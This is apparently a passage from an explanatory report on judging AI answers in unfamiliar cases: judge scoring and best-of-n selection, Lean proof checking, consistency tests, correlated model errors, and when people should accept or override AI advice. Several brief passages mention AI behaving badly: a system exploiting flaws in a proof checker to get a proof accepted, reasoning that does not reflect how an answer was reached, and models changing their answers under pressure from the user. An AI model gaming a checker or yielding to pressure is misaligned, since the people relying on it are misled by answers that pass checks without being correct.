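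Developers often check an AI judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with trusted scores over a large set of outputs. Liu and colleagues warn that the usual accuracy measures may not reflect how well a reward model does at best-of-n selection. A small invented example shows how much a judge's measured accuracy can differ from its performance at selection.

| Question | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
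|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Easy | B | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Hard | C | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hard | D | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.98, yet the judge picks the worse answer to each question. It has learned which question is hard, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

To separate these abilities, a tester can split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's difference from that average:

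$$S_{x,i} = \bar S_x + (S_{x,i} - \bar S_x)$$

Here $S_{x,i}$ is the score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$. After doing the same for true quality, the tester calculates the correlation between the differences alone, which is almost −1 in the example.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected those differences, which don't affect which answer to a prompt the judge picks.

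Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

$$\frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

The result was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of the pairs were tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the same judge which of two answers was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. So the judge could often pick the better answer even when its separate scores didn't distinguish the two. However, the test included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the results. In a stricter test with four candidates,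 comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers separately.

Newer or stronger judges may do much better. Landesberg tested five others on 500 prompts. One of them, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and captured 69.4% of the possible gain. But all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

The choice of candidate answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, though it was no better at choosing between similar answers. In a small pilot of the opposite situation, where a single model wrote several answers to each of 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. A hospital that uses an AI judge to choose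 between diagnoses for an unusual patient would need a within-patient figure measured on unusual patients whose candidate diagnoses are all plausible.

Within-prompt accuracy is the wrong test for decisions that require comparing answers to different prompts, such as choosing the best 30% of a large collection of answers to keep as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average for other answers to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the answers each model selected became less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They also trained several versions of a reward model. The version that was most accurate within prompts selected a worse set of answers than one that had also learned the average quality of the answers to each prompt.

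## Look for evidence that needs no record of similar cases

A doctor can't look up how often an AI advisor was right about an illness that nobody has described before. A mathematician with an open problem and an engineer with a new kind of bridge are in the same position. All three may still have good reasons to accept an AI system's answer, and the best is that someone can check the answer itself. Knowing that the system used a sound method is weaker evidence, and knowing that its answers are consistent with each other or that other systems agree is weaker still.

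### Answers that can be checked

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for more than fifteen years. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of the run, and it passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how often the writer is wrong.

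Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right before the check, and the check accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

If only 1% of a system's proofs are right, and a checker accepts all the right ones and one in 10,000 of the wrong ones, a proof it accepts is 99% likely to be right. So a strong check can justify trusting an answer even when the system has a terrible record or no record.

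The same formula applies to the doctor. If the AI advisor's suggestions for very unusual patients are right only 20% of the time, but a laboratory test for the suggested disease is positive in 99% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't, a positive result raises the chance that the patient has it to 96%. The advisor helped by suggesting the disease, and the doctor doesn't have to trust it beyond that.

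The calculation assumes that the checker's error rate also holds for the answers this system produces. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find the checker's mistakes, as in selection by an AI judge. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses a 17.4-million-line AI proof, written in Lean, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding a proof of that length will probably take years, so for now people have to rely on the check. Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean's core have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws. But he also notes that nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been retracted.

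Scott Aaronson believed the proof of his own conjecture before he understood it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he gives two reasons. The proof had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Often no human expert has understood the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released in one day that October. Some had Lean certificates, but people had understood almost none of the proofs.

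### Checking the question as well as the answer

Like any proof checker, Lean can't confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, so someone has to check that separately.

It is hard to state mathematical problems correctly in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements. Experts review each statement before adding it, but the project has still had to correct 291 that didn't say what was intended. At least 83% of these mistakes arose in translating an accurate sentence into Lean. In the rest, the original text was incomplete or wrong. When automated provers solve a problem in the collection, most of the results reveal that the problem was badly stated, so a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to check the statement again.

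AI systems can't yet reliably find these mistakes themselves. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory, reports that three wrongly stated goals survived several rounds of the AI's own review before a person caught them by constructing counterexamples. Sometimes nobody is sure what the right statement is. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI proof that settled one version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it wasn't clear whether that was the intended version.

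The best protection is for someone else to write down the question before the system answers it. When people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, they could confirm it against a statement already in the Formal Conjectures collection, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. A hospital can similarly decide which test result would confirm a diagnosis before it asks the AI advisor for one.

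Even a correct proof of the right statement can be misused. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, one that experts already doubted, and does not affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers.

People can benefit from formal proof without being experts in it. Alexeev and Mixon weren't experts in Lean, so for *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) they had ChatGPT write nearly all of a Lean proof thousands of lines long, which they wouldn't have trusted in ordinary language. But most questions outside mathematics have no formal version, and even within mathematics, the vast majority of open problems call for a general proof rather than an object that a computer can test (*FrontierMath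 Erdős*, 2026).

### Mechanisms that still apply

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of predicting a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Nobody can check that today, but an astronomer could make a very good case for such a prediction, because the Earth and Moon will move according to the same laws in 2130 as they do now.

A mechanism can support an AI system's answer in the same way. Suppose an AI advisor recommends a dose for a patient whose kidneys work at 10% of their normal rate, which is lower than for anyone in its training data. The average level of a drug in the blood is

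$$\text{level} = \frac{\text{dose per hour}}{\text{clearance}}$$

where clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. If the drug leaves the body only through the kidneys, clearance is 10% of normal, so the patient needs about a tenth of the usual dose. A recommendation of half the usual dose would produce five times the intended level, and the doctor can see that without any record of similar patients.

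The argument fails if the mechanism is incomplete. If 30% of the drug normally leaves through the liver, and the liver is healthy, clearance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of normal. A doctor who forgot the liver would give this patient about a quarter of the right dose. A mechanism may also hold only within limits. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is heavy enough to deform it permanently. So the doctor needs a reason to think the mechanism covers this case and that nothing else interferes.

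To support answers that nobody recalculates, the mechanism must also be the one the system used. A model trained on ordinary patients may have learned a rule that gives doses similar to the formula's within the usual range and very different ones outside it. A tester can check for this in an afternoon by inventing patients whose kidneys work at 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of normal and comparing the system's recommended doses with the formula's.

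Even a system that certainly contains the right sort of mechanism can make many mistakes. The physics-based weather model, for example, raised many false alarms.

### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar case

An unusual case often consists of ordinary parts. Designing a new kind of bridge may involve a hundred calculations, all routine. If a system gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is $p^n$.

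| Accuracy on each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

A system that seems excellent at every step can therefore be unreliable over a long chain. (The final answer may be right a bit more often than this, because some mistakes don't affect it.)

Mistakes usually aren't independent. Whatever the dependence between them, if step $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the chance that all the steps are right satisfies

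$$1 - \sum_i (1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If a system gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right is between 50% and 95%. The chance is highest when all the mistakes fall on the same cases. This makes the average better than the table suggests, but it concentrates the failures in those cases. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time in ordinary cases and 50% of the time in rare ones, which are 0.5% of the total. Its average accuracy per step is 98.8%, which looks fine. But if mistakes are independent within each type of case, it gets all ten steps right in 90% of ordinary cases and only 0.1% of rare ones. A record of accuracy on each step is useful only if the step is still a familiar type when the case as a whole is unusual.

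Splitting a case into steps helps mainly because people can check each step. If a reviewer catches and corrects 90% of the mistakes at each step, a 5% error rate per step falls to 0.5%, and the chance of completing ten steps without an error rises from about 60% to 95%. The benefit disappears if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system.

Deciding how to split the case into steps is itself a step with no record. An AI system could get every calculation it lists right and still leave out one that matters. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge allowed for the steady pressure of the wind but not for the way it would make the deck twist, and the bridge collapsed in 1940, a few months after it opened.

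### Contradictory answers

People can sometimes show that an AI system is wrong without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test whether a system's answers to a set of questions are related in the way the true answers must be. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong.

Their main example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can't tell whether a particular rating is right, but even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must have the same rating. For instance, if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win.

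| Change that shouldn't affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

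Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Increasing search eightfold reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. The researchers found up to nine times as many bad positions when they looked for them with an algorithm instead of at random.

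They also asked two language models, both now old, to forecast events. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sports record never get worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
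| Two ways of calculating the chance of two events together agree | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Telling GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question reduced failures of the first rule to 2.9%, but failures of the second rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So a developer who trains a system to pass one check can't assume that it has become more consistent in general.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. We can tell that something went wrong in those cases without knowing the right decision in any of them.

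Consistency checks suit rare cases because they don't need an answer key. Suppose a tester takes 50 unusual cases, writes each in two equivalent ways, and gets contradictory answers to ten of them. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least ten of the 100 answers are wrong. In general, if a share $d$ of the pairs are contradictory, the error rate is at least $d/2$.

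There is no matching upper limit. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance never breaks the first two rules in the table. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no inconsistency doesn't mean there are no mistakes.

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question many times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed data in which several models answered each difficult science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question were the same, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Its most common answer was wrong on about 52% of all the questions, so high agreement was very little evidence that an answer was right. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, repeated itself less, and its agreement was a better sign of a correct answer. These models are old, but newer ones can have the same problem, because a model that has learned a mistake will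 make it every time.

### A second opinion from another model

Asking a different model should help more if it doesn't make the same mistakes, but different models share many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

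If $n$ judges are equally reliable and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$, their average varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges someone adds, this number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are worth no more than two and a half.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families as they judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for products in online shops.

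| Panel | Number of judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. ("Right" here means agreeing with most of 100 people, and some of the questions were ones on which people disagree.)

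A vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared. But the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it is equivalent to far fewer independent votes than it has judges.

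Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a second expert's agreement is evidence only if the second would be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Agreement multiplies the odds that the first expert is right by the ratio of those two probabilities. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the ratio is 1, so the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence.

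For the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, a second model's agreement is only weak evidence that the first is right. Each was right about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, agreement would multiply the odds that the first model is right by 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, and its chance of error would fall from 8% to less than 1%. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, the second model agrees 96% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.96/0.60 = 1.6, and the chance of error falls from 8% to about 5%.

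A less accurate model can give almost as useful a second opinion if it makes different mistakes. The small open models in the same study were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at just 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the same calculation, agreement from one of them multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Agreement between separately built models can therefore be better evidence than agreement within an ensemble, but choosing models from different companies isn't enough to ensure that their mistakes differ. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with one another.

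Disagreement between models is useful too, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. Two of the leading models would disagree on about 6% of questions, and those questions would include 40% of the first model's mistakes. If the two models' errors were independent, the questions they disagreed on would include 92% of the first model's mistakes.

All these figures come from ordinary test questions. On a rare type of case, the models may share a gap in their training data, and measuring how correlated their errors are would require labelled cases that nobody has. Hossain and colleagues also found that when only some of the judges share a weakness, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

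### The layperson's problem

Goldman asks how a layperson who knows too little to judge a subject directly can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and the appraisals behind them, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Someone who consults an AI advisor about an unusual case has the same problem, but not all five sources are equally available.

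Goldman thinks **track records** may be the best source of evidence. A layperson in 2130 can see whether an eclipse predicted for that year happens, and can trust an astronomer whose earlier predictions came true. An AI system has no such record on a rare type of case, but its record on other cases that were new at the time may partly replace it. If a company had asked an AI advisor about 30 kinds of problem it had never met, and it was right about 27 of them, that record would be better evidence about the thirty-first than a million routine successes. The method used to check the system's answers can also have a track record when the system doesn't, as the proof checker Lean does.

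**Credentials** for an AI system are mostly benchmark scores and approvals based on them. Both reflect average performance, so they are weak evidence about a rare type of case unless an evaluator tested that type.

**Interests and biases** remain useful evidence because they can be investigated before anyone knows the answer. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A buyer can similarly ask whether an AI advisor has been tested only by the company that sells it. AI judges also have biases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that they favour models similar to themselves, and Kim and colleagues found that they overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

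**Agreement** survives in the reduced form described above.

**Arguments** give a layperson a direct reason to believe a conclusion if they can verify the premises and follow the logic. If they can't, Goldman suggests, it may still be reasonable to favour the expert who answers every objection over the one who doesn't, even if the layperson can't evaluate the answers. He adds that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Such replies are even weaker evidence from a chatbot, which can answer any objection fluently within seconds. An AI advisor's arguments are therefore useful mainly when someone can verify them.

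### Written reasoning and interpretability tools

Written reasoning gives a person something to verify and tends to improve the answers. In Ding's data, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the science questions by about seven percentage points. When at least 80% of its answers to the same question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 28% of the time with reasoning and 39% without. An error rate of 28% is still far too high for anyone to act on a repeated answer without checking it.

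Reading the reasoning is more likely to reveal a bad answer than to confirm a good one. For example, it would often have warned a person about the models that answered maths problems despite a missing number. But reasoning can be wrong and still convince expert readers. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how mathematicians didn't notice a gap in ChatGPT's draft of a proof until after Aristotle, an automated prover, had finished a formal version. They had to translate that version back into ordinary language to find out that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

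The written steps also may not have produced the answer. A doctor can partly test this. If the AI advisor gives a low sodium level as the reason for its diagnosis, the doctor can change the level to normal and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the diagnosis and the confidence stay the same, the sodium level probably had little effect on the answer. If either changes, the sodium level mattered, though the advisor may still be wrong about what it means.

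Researchers use interpretability tools to look for the causes of an answer in the numbers the model computes on the way to it. The test for information about ladders inside Go networks was a simple example. Finding too little of this information was a good reason to doubt a network's judgment, but finding enough wouldn't have shown that the network used it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can change the relevant internal numbers and see whether the answer changes as it should.

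No tool can yet fully explain how a large model reached a particular answer, but partial explanations can still help with an unusual case because they don't depend on knowing the right answer. If altering the model's internal representation of kidney function doesn't change the dose it recommends, the doctor has good reason to reject the recommendation. If the dose changes in the right direction, that supports the argument from the mechanism, but the doctor should still calculate the dose from the formula.

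## Decide whether to accept, check, hand over or override

Whether to rely on an AI system in a rare case depends on how it compares, on that type of case, with the fallback, meaning whoever or whatever would decide instead. An AI advisor that is right in half of rare cases is still worth using if the only alternative is a doctor who is right in a third of them. A human expert's average accuracy can be as misleading as an AI system's, because the expert may have no practice with that type of case either.

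The human judgment available in place of the AI's varies from place to place. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models diagnosed rare blood diseases from admission records about as accurately as physicians did. Seeing the models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. A junior doctor on a night shift may therefore have good reason to give an AI's answer more weight than a specialist would.

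The people who take over from an AI can also get worse at the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes research on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for bowel growths that can become cancerous. They found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% when working without the AI in the three months afterwards. There was no control group, so differences between the patients may explain the drop. Still, a hospital that plans to fall back on its doctors should measure how well they do now without the AI, rather than rely on figures from before it had the AI.

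Someone who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, check it first, hand the case over to the fallback, or override the answer because of something they know.

### The broken leg

Meehl's review found that formulas usually predict better than clinicians, but he also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his habits. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury makes it almost certain that he won't go and the formula has no variable for it.

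Uniqueness alone doesn't justify an override. Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected to applying an 80% reoffending rate to an individual delinquent because that person either will reoffend or won't. Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but so are the cases a formula gets right. A doctor who says "this patient is different" therefore has to say what the difference is and why it matters.

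If the formula gives a probability $p$ that the professor will go, a new fact should reverse the prediction only if

$$\frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{he stays home})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{he goes})} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 90%, the fact has to be more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays home as on evenings when he goes. A fresh fracture easily passes. If the observer has only noticed that he looks tired, and this is twice as common before evenings at home, the chance that he goes falls from 90% to 82%, and the formula's prediction is still the better bet. The more reliable a system is on a type of case, the stronger the fact has to be. For a yes-or-no answer with a 96% chance of being right, the ratio has to exceed 24, but for one with a 50% chance, even a mildly informative fact is enough. (This assumes that the system hasn't already used the fact and that both kinds of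 mistake are equally bad.)

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons to let people override a rule: the data may contain errors, and the case may involve unusual facts. Either way, the person should be able to name the problem, and a colleague should be able to confirm it.

A vague feeling that something is wrong doesn't meet this standard, but it can justify a check or a step that is easy to undo. The fire officer couldn't explain why he ordered his crew out of the burning house, but they could have gone back in if the floor had held.

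Meehl's formula had no place to enter a broken leg, but people can usually tell a modern AI advisor about one. They should do this before overriding it, preferably in a fresh conversation and without hinting at the answer they want, since some models change their answers under pressure from the user. If the advisor still predicts that the injured person will go to the cinema and can't give a good reason, they should override it.

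### How overrides turn out

Studies of real overrides suggest that people far too often think they have found an exception that justifies overriding the system, though the most recent study is fairly encouraging. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, before making a final choice. The teams did better than the humans or the AI systems alone. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and in 1.7% of cases they gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one.

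The mistakes were concentrated where people most needed help. When one AI teammate agreed with the humans' wrong answer, the humans missed the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When humans and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost no help in telling which was right. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers. Trivia is a favourable setting because people can often recognise a right answer once somebody suggests it. An unusual medical diagnosis is rarely that easy to recognise.

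Doctors gained little from GPT-4, now a very old model, in a trial that Sánchez describes. Fifty physicians worked through six complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little. They may have rejected good suggestions or asked the model poor questions. So a hospital can't assume that having a doctor review an AI's answer improves the final decision.

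The most detailed evidence comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A formula estimates each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, then usually recommends release. The judges often override it.

This comparison has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others, so the researchers used outcomes under lenient judges to estimate how the people detained by strict judges would have behaved. They also compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate, so a judge who was merely stricter didn't count as less accurate.

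On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% of them did no better than chance at choosing when to override it. The other 10% beat the formula.

The better and worse judges had similar experience and overrode the formula about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the formula lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

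These results are a strong argument against letting everyone override a formula freely. They are weaker evidence about broken-leg cases, because the study didn't separate the few overrides based on a decisive fact from the many based on an impression. A judge could be right in every override based on a decisive fact and still do worse than the formula overall.

Angelova and colleagues also summarise other research, most of which points the same way:

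- Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information.
- Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. This may be a sign of useful expertise.
- Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from guidelines for a common heart rhythm disorder.
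- Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires.

A hospital can best find out whether overrides help by recording the reason for each one and what happened next. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper argues that each override contains useful information about what the system lacks, although people usually treat such rates as a failure. Since the bail judges differed so much in skill, the hospital should examine results by doctor and by type of reason. It might then let some doctors override the AI on their own and ask others to get a colleague's agreement.

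Fear of blame can also affect the choice. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, which fits the idea that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the decision goes wrong. A doctor may accept an AI's answer for the same reason, even when overriding it would be better for the patient.

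### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein agreed that algorithms need human supervision, but warned that supervisors become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a hospital would normally see, and no patient's health depended on the ratings, so the effect in practice could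 be quite different.

People can also take the lack of an alert from an AI as a sign that nothing is wrong. Of the cancers that an AI had missed, ten British breast-screening readers in a small study typically found 71% unaided, but only 39% when they used the AI. This is especially worrying for the rare cases that a detector misses.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to verify, as it often is in unusual cases.

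A reviewer who rarely sees an error has little reason to keep looking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people tend to monitor highly reliable systems less well. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely on such systems less than their accuracy justifies. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true because someone can needlessly reject many good answers and still miss the one serious failure.

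In the running example, suppose someone reviews the AI's answers to unflagged cases. About one answer in 25 is wrong, but only about one in 7,600 is a wrong answer to a rare case. At 50 cases a day, the reviewer would see a wrong answer to a rare case roughly every 150 working days.

It can even be rational to stop checking. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a document takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of documents contain an error. A reviewer who bases this calculation on the time lost to an ordinary error will stop checking too soon if the rare errors do far more damage.

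AI assistance can still help. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. But how people review the AI's answers matters. Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the AI's, as the trivia teams did, which at least keeps a record of any disagreement.

Reviewers also miss rare things when no AI is involved. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Practising on more of the rare cases can help. On a medical labelling app where 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous, people missed fewer when half of their practice images were cancerous instead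 of 20%. A hospital could regularly give its reviewers old rare cases to practise on and tell them how they did.

### The cost of handing over flagged cases

In the running example, the AI is right on 92.0% of the 545 flagged cases and the human on 89.6%. But the AI gets about 24 of the rare ones wrong and the human only about seven, so whether the hospital should leave these cases to the AI depends on how harmful those errors are.

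The table gives the total cost of errors under three policies. An ordinary error always costs 1 unit.

| Cost of a rare error | AI decides everything | Human decides everything | Human decides flagged cases, AI the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 423 | 1,003 | 436 |
| 10 | 648 | 1,070 | 512 |
| 100 | 2,898 | 1,745 | 1,265 |
| 1,000 | 25,398 | 8,495 | 8,803 |

Handing over flagged cases does the least total harm when a rare error is between about 2 and 650 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Above that, it is better for the human to decide every case, because the detector misses some rare ones. It misses 2.5 on average, and giving those to the human would prevent 0.875 errors. But nobody knows which unflagged cases are rare, so the human would have to decide all of them and would make 567 more ordinary errors than the AI. The threshold of about 650 is the number of extra ordinary errors for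 each rare error prevented (567 divided by 0.875).

The table doesn't include the human's time. At a factor of 1,000, the human-only policy saves 308 units but requires a person to decide 9,455 more cases. If the time spent on each case is worth more than about 0.03 units, handing over only the flagged cases is again the better policy.

The calculation also assumes that the detector's success rates hold for these cases, that within each type of case its flags are unrelated to whether the human or the AI would be right, and that the AI's answer doesn't influence the human's decision. Perhaps most doubtfully, it assumes that the human is as accurate when given only flagged cases as when given the usual mix.

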